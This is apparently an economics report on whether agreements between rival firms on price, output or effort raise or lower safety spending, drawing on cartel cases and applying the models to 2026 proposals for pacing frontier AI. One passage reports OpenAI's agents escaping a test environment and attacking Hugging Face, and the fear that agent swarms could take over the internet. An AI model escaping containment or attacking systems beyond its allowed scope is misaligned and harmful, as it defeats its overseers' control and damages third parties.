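δ(1 − ρ)[π(agree) − π(compete)] ≥ (1 − δ)[π(cheat) − π(agree)]

In the worked example, the agreed effort is about €17 of added value. A maker that adds €25 instead earns an extra €46,000 every season until the firms can revise their effort, then loses €44,000 every season after that. With δ at 0.9, the firms must be able to revise their effort at least once every 8.7 seasons on average. If they choose effort only once, they cannot sustain the agreement. Both conditions also assume that a firm notices a breach promptly, and hidden progress weakens them just as it weakens pacing among AI developers.

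Full coordination is easier to keep than either. If a helmet maker exceeded the agreed effort of €18, its rival would find out before the two firms set the season's output. If the rival then refused to cooperate on output, the maker would earn at most €1,578,000 that season, less than the €1,620,000 it would earn by complying. Steen and Sørgard describe a related result by Martin (1995), in which cooperation on research helps firms sustain collusion on prices because a breach in the product market ends both. Firms that start with an agreement about release therefore have two reasons to extend it to safety effort: higher profit and better enforcement. Extending it would lower that effort.

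Fershtman and Muller examined whether rivalry over investment could also undermine an agreement on price. They found that, under a stricter definition of equilibrium, only the outcome with a stable agreement remains.

### Firms that stay outside

Few agreements cover every firm in a market. When members cut output, a firm outside the agreement can sell more at the higher price. The table shows outcomes for three identical helmet makers (A = 1, γ = 0.5, r = 2) if each chooses its own effort and only some agree on output.

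| | Effort | Output | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement, each maker | 0.227 | 0.409 | 0.116 |
| Two makers agree, each member | 0.269 | 0.348 | 0.110 |
| Two makers agree, the outsider | 0.244 | 0.448 | 0.141 |
| All three agree, each maker | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 |

The outsider gains 22 per cent and the members lose 5 per cent, so every maker would rather be the one that stays out. But the agreement raises the outsider's effort too, because a firm that sells more helmets earns more from improving them. An output agreement that some makers don't join can therefore still improve safety across the market, if the members have some other reason to keep to it.

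This outsider is no better at making helmets than the members. Cheikbossian and Mahenc (2012), in *Cooperation in the Presence of an Advantaged Outsider*, study how a more efficient firm affects cooperation among the others when that firm makes its best response each period. For safety agreements, Schinkel raises the related problem of free riding. Joint effort is most useful when effort benefits everyone in the industry, but then each firm would like the others to form the coalition without it.

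Membership can also change because firms enter or leave the market. Steen and Sørgard extend the capacity model to four firms, with capacity costing 0.23 per unit. A price agreement raises the industry's total capacity from 0.62 to 0.82 but lowers profit. If two firms then left, total capacity would fall to 0.54, below its original level. Steen and Sørgard think such a large exit unlikely, but safety effort could also rise and then fall below its original level if an unprofitable agreement drove firms out.

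## What happened in industries that coordinated prices, output or effort

No published study seems to have measured how an agreement on price or output changes what rivals spend on safety. Economists have instead measured factory capacity, patents, research budgets, advertising and flight schedules, none of which measures safety. Spare capacity doesn't prevent accidents, a patent can cover almost anything, and flight schedules, unlike maintenance, are visible to passengers. The evidence can show whether firms that stop competing at release start competing harder beforehand, but not whether they would direct the extra spending at preventing harm.

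Two cases are more directly relevant to safety. A study of American airlines measured accidents, although the airlines had no agreement with each other. The closest case to a safety agreement between rivals is European car makers' agreement on how thoroughly to clean diesel exhaust, which mostly harms people other than the car's buyer.

### A cement cartel that shared sales by capacity

Norway's cement makers sold through a joint office from 1923. The office set total domestic sales and divided them among the firms in proportion to their capacity. Because the cartel was legal, good records survive. *On the Workings of a Cartel* (Röller and Steen, 2006) uses them to study the three firms from 1955 until they merged in 1968. The case tests the prediction that firms with an output agreement will invest in whatever earns them a larger share.

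The agreement put no limit on capacity. A firm that built more than it could sell at home exported the rest, at a price below the full cost of producing it. But the extra capacity also increased the firm's home quota. If a firm has a share s of total capacity Q, another tonne of capacity raises its home sales by (1 − s)H/Q tonnes, where H is the industry's home sales. Each of those tonnes earns the home price P instead of the export price R. The firm therefore keeps building until the cost of a tonne, c, reaches

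c = R + (1 − s)(H/Q)(P − R)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that three equal firms export 40 per cent of their output, and that cement sells for 400 kroner at home and 250 abroad. Each firm will then pay up to 310 kroner to produce another tonne, although the industry can sell that tonne only abroad, for 250.

Röller and Steen report that production rose by 150 per cent between 1955 and 1968, while Norwegian consumption rose by 50 per cent. Their evidence counts against two other explanations, that the firms overestimated demand and that they built capacity to keep competitors out. In 1957 one of the firms forecast consumption of 1.35 million tonnes for 1967, and the actual figure was 1.358 million. Producers elsewhere in Europe had the same motive to keep competitors out, but expanded their exports much later. Before the mid-1950s, Norwegian firms needed government permission to expand,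 which helps explain why the race began when it did.

The next table shows how much better or worse off each group would have been in 1968 under two alternatives to the cartel, in millions of kroner.

| Alternative to the cartel | Producers | Norwegian consumers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger to monopoly | +48 | −37 | +11 |
| Quantity competition | −107 | +237 | +131 |

By 1968 the losses on exports were so large that even a monopoly would have been better for the country than the cartel, and competition would have been better still. The capacity race used up part of the firms' gain from higher prices, but they kept the rest, so the cartel still left them better off than competition would have. In the extreme case, Fershtman and Gandal's capacity model predicts that firms end up worse off than under competition.

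The welfare figures depend on the assumption that firms responded to the sharing rule as the theory predicts, because Röller and Steen infer costs from the condition above. Their cost estimates have a correlation of 0.96 with accounting data, but this falls to 0.59 for year-to-year changes. They also estimate demand from fewer than thirty annual observations and assume that it kept the same form after the merger. The growth of production beyond consumption is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on any of these assumptions.

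Output quotas based on capacity had similar results elsewhere. A German coal cartel formed in 1919 allotted output to its members in proportion to their capacity, according to a 1932 account cited by Steen and Sørgard. The members' capacity eventually exceeded their peak output in the boom by about 25 per cent. Dick (1992) examined Japanese export cartels that set minimum prices between 1950 and 1985. Only four of twelve cartelised industries did well, and three of those four had restricted quantities as well as prices. Twelve industries are too few to settle much, but the pattern fits the theory that firms gain more from a price agreement if they also restrict other forms of competition.

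If quotas depended on safety, this kind of race would presumably shift towards safety. But safety has no unit that is as easy to count as a tonne of cement capacity. If quotas depended on a test score, firms would spend money on raising the score, whether or not a better score meant fewer accidents.

### Patents and research during price-fixing

Research is a better stand-in for safety effort than capacity is, because research can improve the product. *Price-Fixing Cartels and Firm Innovation* (Kang, 2025) covers all 461 known cartel cases outside finance that US authorities uncovered between 1975 and 2016, involving 1,818 firms. It tests the main prediction about deployment coordination, which is that firms that fix prices but choose their research separately will do more research.

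Kang compares colluding firms with firms in neighbouring markets within the same broader industry, over the four years before and after a cartel began, then repeats the comparison for the cartel's end. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of lasting differences between firms and of shocks that hit a whole industry in a given year.

| Measure | Change after a cartel began | Change after it ended |
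|---|---|---|
| Patents | +28% | −7% (not significant) |
| Patents weighted by later citations | +27% | −27% |
| Patents among the most cited tenth | +20% | +6% (not significant) |
| Research spending, listed companies only | +16% | −7% (not significant) |
| Number of technology fields | +16% | −6% (not significant) |

The increases when the cartels started agree with the prediction. The evidence that innovation returned to its earlier level after they ended is weaker than Kang's summary suggests. Only one of the five changes over the four years is statistically distinguishable from zero, and one is in the wrong direction. Kang reasonably explains that firms do not abandon research projects as soon as a cartel collapses, and that they keep patenting earlier work. The decline in patents is clearer over a longer period. Members of the vitamin cartel, which lasted from 1988 to 1999, filed more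 vitamin patents while it operated and returned to their earlier trend afterwards.

Research spending is the measure closest to safety effort, but it also has the least data. When Kang divides the listed companies by revenue growth, the two groups contain only ten and nine colluding firms. The effect in the colluding market may have been larger than Kang's figure, which covers each company's entire research budget, including businesses outside the cartel. In the linear model with r = 2, an output agreement raises spending by 16 per cent if γ is about one third.

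Cartels do not form at random, which is harder to correct for. Kang notes that their members tend to be large firms, which do more research anyway. A firm that expects a productive few years may also have more reason to protect its prices. The data also include only cartels that were caught. The opposite changes seen when cartels begin and end ease some of these doubts, since many cartels end because they are investigated, not because the firms' research prospects have changed.

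The average increase in patents came mostly from industries that were growing quickly or already patented heavily, with little effect elsewhere. Patents rose by 34 per cent in strong cartels and showed no clear change in weak ones. Kang measures a cartel's strength by its members' share of the industry's patents, which limits what this comparison shows, because the strong cartels are partly those whose members patent most. A similar comparison of research spending, with strength measured by sales, found a 23 per cent increase in strong cartels and again no clear change in weak ones.

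Kang also tries to explain why research increased. Competitors outside a cartel benefit from its higher prices too, and their patents rose by about 6 per cent. Kang concludes that extra money explains at least a quarter of the members' increase, and that managers' greater confidence in future profits explains up to three quarters. The linear model produces much the same pattern without any shortage of money or change in confidence. In the earlier example with three helmet makers, an agreement between two of them raised their effort by about 18 per cent and the outsider's by about 7 per cent, because the outsider sold more. Kang's split between money and confidence therefore leaves out the ordinary incentive the theory predicts.

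European cases show a similar pattern. Günster and colleagues (2009) studied cartels that the European Commission fined between 1983 and 2004. Steen and Sørgard report that the study found a significant rise in members' research spending during the cartel years. Günster and colleagues had not set out to test this theory, and the result surprised them. The study has the same selection problem, since it covers only cartels that were caught.

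### British industries after the 1956 cartel law

Studying a change in the law avoids some of the selection problem, because the change ends agreements that firms would have preferred to keep. Price-fixing was common and legal in Britain until the Restrictive Trade Practices Act of 1956, after which firms gradually abandoned most of their agreements. George Symeonidis compared industries that had fixed prices with industries that had not, before and after the Act.

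The results for advertising fit the theory. Steen and Sørgard report that advertising fell in industries where the law brought price competition, although the finding depends on which data Symeonidis uses. Refrigerator makers spent between 3.5 and 4 per cent of sales revenue on advertising in 1958, when they still had an agreement, and 1.1 per cent ten years later, when they competed on price. One industry is weak evidence, however, and advertising can simply move customers from one brand to another.

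The results for innovation do not fit the prediction that coordination at deployment raises research. In *Price Competition, Innovation and Profitability* (2001), Symeonidis counted the innovations that British manufacturers brought to market. In research-intensive industries that had once fixed prices, the end of the agreements had no significant effect on the number of innovations, although the prediction implies that it should have fallen.

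The number of firms may explain part of the difference. The linear model compares the same firms with and without an agreement, but Symeonidis found that these industries became more concentrated after the law, and that profits first fell and then recovered. If some firms leave when the agreement ends, the rest sell more and have a stronger reason to invest, which could hide a fall in research. A count of innovations would also miss small changes in effort. Still, this is the best natural experiment on the question, and it does not support the prediction for research. Kang's estimates come from many more firms but depend more on which firms chose to collude.

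### Fares, service and accidents in the airlines

Until deregulation in 1978, the US Civil Aeronautics Board set airline fares on routes between states and controlled which airlines could serve them. Airlines could not compete on fares, so they offered more flights and better service. By the early 1970s their planes were flying about half full, and much of the protected profit went into empty seats. This resembles firms coordinating on price at deployment but remaining free to choose everything else, and it supports the prediction that a protected margin leads firms to spend more on attracting customers.

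The evidence on flight times is less clear. If airlines compete for passengers at a fixed fare, each may schedule its flights close to a rival's. Borenstein and Netz (1999) compared American departure times in 1975, under regulation, with those in 1986, after deregulation. According to Steen and Sørgard, the comparison did not show substantially more bunching under regulation after allowing for regulation's effect on the number of flights. The evidence from Norway, which deregulated its airlines in 1994, is clearer. Two airlines apparently still colluded on flexible tickets, and on routes that both served they added capacity and scheduled their flights closer together. Passengers got more seats but less choice of when to travel. Firms that don't compete on price may thus spend on whatever takes customers from a rival, even if a different choice would serve customers better.

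Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) examined whether the finances of 35 large American passenger airlines affected their rates of accidents and lesser incidents from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines had higher rates, and the relation was strongest among smaller carriers. This supports one step in the franchise-value argument, that firms with more profit to lose, or more money to spend, are more careful.

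Rose's finding supports only the step from profits to safety, because the study compared airlines with different profits, not airlines with and without an agreement. An old fleet or difficult routes could cause both low profits and accidents. Accidents are also so rare that a single airline's record depends heavily on chance. The industry's accident rate continued to fall after deregulation, even as fares fell and competition increased. Better aircraft and government inspection probably account for much of that decline, so it does not refute Rose's finding, but it shows that the effect of competition was small compared with other influences on safety.

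### An agreement about release dates

Drug companies have made agreements about release timing alone. In a "pay-for-delay" deal, the maker of a branded drug pays the maker of a cheaper generic copy to postpone its launch. A 2013 US Supreme Court ruling made these deals legally riskier. Economists writing for VoxEU used the ruling to study how more competition affected the established companies' research.

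The companies exposed to the ruling suspended fewer drug trials and started more new ones. The helmet example would suggest the opposite, because there weakening an agreement at release reduces effort. The economists also found that easier generic entry may discourage new innovators from entering a drug area, so the effect on total research is uncertain.

The two situations differ in who invests. Both helmet makers improve their products, and the agreement lets the better one sell more. A generic producer copies an existing drug, so the deal protects the old product whether or not its owner develops a new one. The owner may even hold back from developing a new drug because it would take sales from the old one. Delaying a rival's launch can therefore reduce the protected firm's effort, particularly if the rival would have competed with that firm's existing product and not its next one.

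### Car makers that agreed not to clean more than the law required

The theory predicts that firms that choose their effort together and then compete for customers will make less effort, unless spillovers are large. The European Commission's car-emissions decision of July 2021 describes an agreement of this kind. BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group held technical meetings about a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue. Removing more of the nitrogen oxides takes more solution, so a car needs either a larger tank or more frequent refills. From 2009 to 2014 the companies agreed on tank sizes and the distance a car should travel between refills, and shared their estimates of how much solution the cars would use.

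The Commission concluded that the companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but had removed the uncertainty about whether any of them would do so. It fined BMW and Volkswagen about €875 million in total. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. All three admitted their part in the cartel and settled. This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, without price fixing or market division.

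This is the most useful case for judging a safety agreement. The firms were direct competitors who coordinated before release and kept competing for buyers, and the effort would have protected people who never bought the cars. The agreement capped effort, as the theory predicts.

But the decision gives no estimate of how much cleaner the cars would have been, because the Commission treated the agreement as unlawful for its purpose and did not have to estimate its effect. Prosecutions also cannot show how often coordination on effort does harm, because authorities rarely prosecute cooperation that helps. In the same case, the Commission did not object to a common standard for the AdBlue filler neck or to joint work on dosing software.

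The decision also poses a problem for the simple theory of harm to outsiders. If buyers don't care about exhaust and nobody charges the firm for it, each firm would stop at the legal minimum without needing an agreement. The companies must have thought that one of them might go further. Some buyers may have wanted cleaner cars. A company might also have feared that regulators would see from a rival's better system what was possible and tighten the rules for everyone.

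The linear model can represent that fear as a negative spillover, in which one firm's effort directly reduces the value of the other's product. In the worked example, safety coordination lowers effort by 30 per cent without spillovers, and by 39 per cent if each unit of effort also reduces the value of the rival's product by a tenth of a unit. Firms that expect regulators to learn from the most careful firm have an additional reason to agree that none of them will take more care than the others.

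### The American smog case of 1969

The US Justice Department raised a similar concern in January 1969, when it sued the four largest American car makers and their trade association. It alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back the development and installation of pollution controls. The companies had agreed to share patents on the equipment without royalties. According to the complaint, they had also agreed that no company would install a device before the others.

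Events in California in 1964 suggest that the companies could have moved faster. They had said that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. The state then approved four devices from outside suppliers, which made controls compulsory on new cars. After that, the companies announced that their own systems would be ready for the 1966 models. The case ended later in 1969 with a consent decree that prohibited the alleged conduct. The companies admitted nothing and the case never went to trial, so the government's allegations were not proved in court.

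In the linear model, firms put in far more effort when they share all their results and choose effort jointly than when they do neither. The car makers shared their results under the patent agreement, yet the alleged outcome was delay. The model's favourable result depends on buyers paying for the improvement, and a driver gains almost nothing from fitting a device to one car in a city of millions. Sharing the technology therefore spread a benefit that earned the companies no revenue. The companies moved faster because of a legal requirement and because suppliers outside the agreement wanted to sell the equipment.

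### Washing machines and a minimum for everyone

Firms have also agreed to raise effort together. Producers and importers with over 90 per cent of European sales agreed through CECED, the European association of appliance makers, to stop making or importing the least energy-efficient washing machines. In 1999 the European Commission exempted the agreement from the cartel ban. It accepted that the agreement reduced buyers' choice and might raise the price of the cheapest machines. But it estimated that a typical buyer would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months, depending on use and electricity prices. It also estimated that the environmental benefit to society was more than seven times the increase in purchase costs.

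Unlike the German car makers, who had set a maximum, the companies in this agreement set a minimum, so each could still make a more efficient machine than its rivals and use it to win customers. European energy labels also showed buyers and competitors how each model performed, so a breach would have been easy to see.

In the linear model, two identical helmet makers without spillovers would not volunteer for an effort floor above the level each chooses separately, because both would earn less. The appliance makers must have had reasons that the model leaves out. Makers that already specialised in efficient machines would gain when others stopped selling cheap ones. All of them may have preferred a voluntary agreement to a law, and ending sales of the cheapest machines could raise average prices.

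The Commission's figures were forecasts made when deciding whether to allow the agreement, not measurements of its effects. Some inefficient models would probably have disappeared anyway. The benefits were also easier to secure than those of most safety work, because the buyer of an efficient machine saves money. The Dutch authority later rejected the chicken and coal plans, under which buyers would mostly have paid for benefits to others. This shows how much the legal result can depend on whether the buyers themselves benefit.

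### Whether coordination at one stage spreads to the other

An agreement that covers only one of two decisions when firms sign it may later cover both. When firms do joint research, for example, the concern is that people who meet to discuss the research will also discuss prices.

Goeree and Helland (2008) tested this with a 1993 change in American policy, which offered better terms to cartel members who confessed and so made price-fixing riskier. If firms joined research ventures only for the research, the change should not have affected whether they joined. *R&D Cooperatives and Market Collusion* (Hinloopen, Smrkolj and Wagener, 2016) reports that firms became less likely to join. Goeree and Helland conclude that the ventures existed at least partly to help firms collude. Steen and Sørgard are more cautious, because other changes after 1993 could also have reduced participation, and because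 studies of this kind assume a link between an industry's concentration and collusion.

Duso and colleagues (2014) found that research partners' combined market share fell after they joined a venture if they sold competing products, and rose if they were not direct rivals. A combined share would be expected to fall if partners secretly cut output and outsiders took some of their customers. In the example with three helmet makers, an output agreement between two of them lowers their combined share from 67 to 61 per cent.

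But the partners' share would also fall if, without colluding on price, they did less research together than they would have done apart. The linear model predicts this when spillovers are small. The finding is therefore consistent with either explanation. Either is a bad sign for a safety agreement between close rivals, because it could lead to higher prices or less effort.

Laboratory experiments can separate the two, because the experimenter sees every decision. Suetens (2008) found that participants who belonged to a joint research venture were more likely to collude on price. This is the most direct evidence that coordination spreads from one decision to another, though participants in a laboratory don't risk prosecution and play for small sums. But Steen and Sørgard describe another experiment, by Nicklisch (2008), in which joint decisions on advertising could weaken collusion on price.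 The size of this effect depended on how much one firm's advertising helped the other.

Some real firms also seem to have coordinated effort for years while competing on price. Gasmi and colleagues (1992) compared several models of how Coca-Cola and Pepsi behaved between 1968 and 1986, and the best fit was one in which they colluded on advertising but not on price. Roberts and Samuelson (1988) could not reject the hypothesis that American cigarette makers chose advertising to maximise joint profit between 1971 and 1982. Both studies infer coordination from sales and spending figures, without direct evidence of an agreement. They suggest that the spread of coordination from effort to price is a risk to watch for but not a certainty.

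If firms that coordinate research also coordinate prices, their effort may rise. Hinloopen and colleagues model research that gradually lowers production costs, and compare a pair of firms that coordinate only their research with a pair that also collude on price. The colluding firms develop a wider range of technologies and are less likely to abandon one. Some technologies initially cost more to produce than any buyer would pay, and only the colluding firms would find them worth developing. This agrees with the linear model, in which full coordination always produces more effort than safety coordination. Buyers pay for the extra effort through higher prices, except where the product would not otherwise have existed.

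The model predicts that effort falls when coordination spreads from output to investment. The Norwegian cement makers first agreed on sales, and by the early 1960s they were also negotiating over the cost of their capacity race. Steen and Sørgard quote an account of those talks in which the firms were dissatisfied that nobody coordinated expansion and soon saw large benefits in a full merger. They merged in 1968, when their existing agreement ran out, and the new company closed the excess plants in the 1970s. The merger ended wasteful investment in cement capacity, but if the firms had been competing for quotas through safety effort, it would have removed their reason to make that effort.

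## Judging the 2026 proposals to coordinate the pace of AI

Most of the 2026 proposals concern how quickly firms make their product more powerful, a choice the helmet makers never faced. The pace of capability development affects both safety effort and release but is distinct from them, so a cap on it needs its own analysis.

### What each proposal would coordinate

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that they asked the US government to back international work on technical methods and rules for controlling how fast automated AI development advances. The signatories wanted the means to slow down later but did not commit any company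 to doing so, so the statement alone leaves firms' incentives unchanged.

Amodei's September essay went further and proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. A company can do this alone, and it changes what others can learn about its work. The second step combines common safety standards with limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, the limits could apply to computing power, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. The firm also describes "capability checkpoints". For example, a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain success rate would have to pass specified alignment checks before its developer could develop it further or release it. The third step would extend coordination to authoritarian governments.

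By November Amodei had turned to legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and a general pacing rule. Within hours, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass human intelligence, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

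The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several companies signed on 29 September, is mostly about safety effort. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the companies agreed to meet regularly, set safety standards, run and check internal controls, hire outside auditors, and have an independent board committee review the results. The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

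| Proposal | What firms would coordinate | Closest arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement | Nothing yet | No coordination |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing, but outsiders see more | No coordination, with more visible effort |
| Common safety standards, including the Accord | Safety effort | Safety coordination |
| Musk's suggestion of withholding new capabilities | Release | Deployment coordination |
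| Limits on computing power, training or AI-led research | Pace of capability development | None of the four |
| Capability checkpoints | Safety effort, as a condition of further development or release | A mixture |

Checkpoints resemble the output agreements that raise effort, because a developer's permission to proceed depends on its safety work. But once a developer passes a checkpoint, further safety work earns it no additional permission, whereas a helmet maker's share of joint output kept growing with its effort.

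### Capping the pace of capability development

Suppose each helmet maker can invest in a second feature that buyers value, such as lower weight. Call this investment u. For an AI developer, u stands for capability. One unit of u or of safety effort v adds one unit of money to what buyers will pay. The two kinds of work may need the same engineers and computers, so let z be the overlap between them, from 0 if they use separate resources to 1 if they use the same ones. Together they cost

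r(u² + v² + 2zuv)/2

One more unit of safety effort costs r(v + zu), so a firm with a large capability programme pays more for safety whenever z is above zero. If the firms compete at release and choose safety effort separately, the return to that unit is M(A + u + v), as in the earlier derivation. If an agreement holds u at the same level in both firms, each chooses

v = [MA + (M − rz)u] / (r − M)

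Lowering the cap raises safety effort if z is greater than M/r and reduces it if z is smaller. When γ = 0.5 and r = 2, M/r is 0.21. The table shows what happens when the firms agree to halve their investment in capability, with A = 1.

| Overlap (z) | Safety effort with no cap | Safety effort with capability halved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.372 | 0.322 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.235 |
| 0.8 | 0.155 | 0.213 |

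A cap frees engineers and computers for safety work, but it also makes the product less attractive, so the firm sells less and earns less from making the product safer. In the first row the cap frees neither, so it only reduces what the firm earns from safety. In the second row the cap raises each firm's profit by about 1 per cent and lowers buyers' surplus by about 9 per cent, not counting any accidents that the extra safety effort prevents.

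A cap on capability therefore works differently from an agreement on price or output. An output agreement gives firms a higher margin on each extra sale, so they compete for sales through quality. Under a capability cap, they still compete on price, and an extra sale is worth no more than before. The cap removes one disadvantage of being careful without adding a reward for it. If neither buyers nor anyone else rewards a kind of safety work, firms will do none of it at any level of the cap, and they will use the engineers freed by the cap for something else.

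The same is true of time, because a limit on everyone's speed removes the penalty that firms in the racing models face for being slow. Such a limit can also reduce danger without any change in effort, because safety research catches up while the firms wait, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### Evidence from Anthropic's delay

Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. According to UA.News, dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities work to safety, monitoring and related teams, and more than 100 other employees are following. The company has also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computer clusters.

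If these engineers are useful in their new jobs, the overlap z is well above zero, which favours a cap. But Anthropic chose both the delay and the transfers. A company that slowed down only because an agreement required it might not move anyone to safety work. Anthropic has continued smaller-scale research during the delay, and Amodei expects this research to make up some of the lost time.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. At that rate, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have the year before.

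Another of Anthropic's rules is more closely aimed at safety effort. For 14 days, a newly trained model that advances the frontier may not help with research on future models, except for safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. If every model helps to build the next, a 14-day wait still allows up to 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait up to six, and a 90-day wait up to four.

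During the wait, the company can use the new model, its best tool, for safety work without giving up any capability research, because the rule already forbids using the model for that. Someone would have to enforce the boundary between the two, however, since research that makes a model easier to control often makes it more useful too.

### Do buyers see safety and pay for it?

There is little evidence on this question. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" that works mainly through hiring. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He says customers sometimes have a similar influence. His account of his own company's strategy includes no figures. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may cite a practice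 just to show that they fit in, which would mislead the other companies about its importance.

Even if the account is accurate, a common standard would change this incentive. A practice helps a company attract recruits only while some other companies lack it, so once a standard requires it everywhere, a company can stand out only by exceeding the standard.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, but this reflects what investors expected, not what customers would pay. It was also a single day's movement, less than two weeks after the company went public.

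Customers probably pay for some safety, because a business loses money when a model gives its clients wrong advice or leaks their data, as in Tsoy's example of travel agencies. But no single customer gains much by paying extra to prevent a disaster that would affect everyone. We don't know how much of a developer's safety budget goes to work that customers can notice. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has demanded documents about safeguards from both companies, along with some of their marketing materials. The investigation might eventually show whether customers could have judged the companies' safety from what they were told.

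### How far do safety methods spread?

Amodei's strategy depends on spillovers, since he expects other companies to adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Once a company publishes a method for training or testing a model, its rivals only have to adapt it. But isolating computers and repairing vulnerabilities mainly protects the company that does it. A single spillover value s for the whole industry would not capture this difference.

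Nobody seems to have measured s for either kind of work. In the linear model, if γ is 0.75, safety coordination produces more effort than no coordination when s is above 0.38, and more than deployment coordination when s is above 0.65. Published methods may well have an s above both thresholds, while internal security probably has an s below both. The value of γ is also uncertain. Amodei says that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that their products are close substitutes, but customers who have built their software around one model may be slow to switch.

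### Would one firm's accident harm the others?

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as though this had happened to it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

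So far, the rest of the industry has borne only part of the consequences of OpenAI's accident. The FTC subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic, and reportedly plans to send demands to other AI companies. But Anthropic's models had been involved in incidents of their own, so its subpoena is weak evidence that OpenAI's accident harmed it. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI alone. Investors did not turn against the whole industry either. Four months after the attack, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record.

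In the earlier notation, w is the weight of the rival's effort in a firm's chance of keeping its profit. For accidents of the size seen so far, w looks fairly small. It would be large for a disaster that led governments to shut down frontier development, but no such disaster has happened. At γ = 0.75, safety coordination protects profit better than deployment coordination when w exceeds 0.07 under quantity competition or 0.36 under price competition. Recent events can't show whether the industry's w is above or below 0.36.

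### Who stays outside, and who checks?

Google DeepMind's chair endorsed pacing in September, but Google has kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker, a weak source, counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic had put general releases of new frontier models on hold. If the count is right, the September endorsements did not hold back Google's releases.

According to Amodei, US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up about 12 to 23 per cent of that lead if Chinese developers did not slow down too. Chinese state media have attacked the plan. *China Daily* objected that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*).

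An outsider matters more for a pace agreement than for the helmet makers' output agreement. The third helmet maker took customers from the members, but it also raised its own safety effort. An AI developer that stays outside can take customers from the members and still cause the accident that the members slowed down to prevent. This is partly why Amodei prefers regulation, which also covers companies unwilling to cooperate.

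Members also need to know that the others are complying, and embedded evaluators could help with this. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed shows that outsiders can measure internal progress if a company lets them in. But thezvi reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, because they want to protect their intellectual property. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* questions the evaluators' independence, and says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Evaluators would also have to be free to tell competitors about a breach, because findings that stay inside a company may make its models safer but cannot reassure its rivals.

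### What these facts imply

A safety agreement can cover several kinds of work with different economics, and the same terms can raise effort in one and lower it in another.

| Kind of safety work | What seems to be true | Arrangement it favours | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability and data security for customers | Customers notice some of it and pay; little reaches rivals | Separate choice of effort, with a minimum that firms may exceed | How much customers pay, and how readily they switch |
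| Methods that companies publish | Rivals can use them | Shared results and joint funding | The spillover, s |
| Preventing an accident that closes the industry | Each firm counts only part of the benefit | A joint or compulsory minimum, with outside checks | Whether customers and governments would punish every firm |
| Protecting people whom nobody compensates | Effort earns nothing | Regulation and liability | The size of the harm, and whether courts would make firms pay |

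In the first row, a release agreement could raise effort on safety further, but only if it gave the safer product a larger share of sales. None of the 2026 proposals does this. If every company holds back a new capability for the same period, whatever its safety record, the delay gives companies time to work on safety but no reason to do so.

In the third row, a release agreement does more than a safety agreement if price competition has left the firms with little profit to lose. Otherwise, the case for a safety agreement is stronger. A capability cap helps in any row where safety effort already earns something and the overlap z is high enough. It can also reduce exposure in the last row, but it does not give firms a reason to protect strangers.

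The common standards in Amodei's second step work best for published safety methods and for disasters that would hurt all the companies. They would do harm if companies also used them to agree on how much reliability to offer customers. Making the standard a minimum removes most of this danger, because in the linear model a minimum below what both firms already do has no effect. This works only if companies remain free to exceed the minimum and to tell customers that they do. The German car makers made the mistake of agreeing not to exceed it.

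Amodei wants liability as well as regulation for uncompensated harm. He argues that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with an AI law. Where victims can prove their case and the company can pay, liability would make part of the harm in the last row an ordinary cost to the company.

### The antitrust dispute

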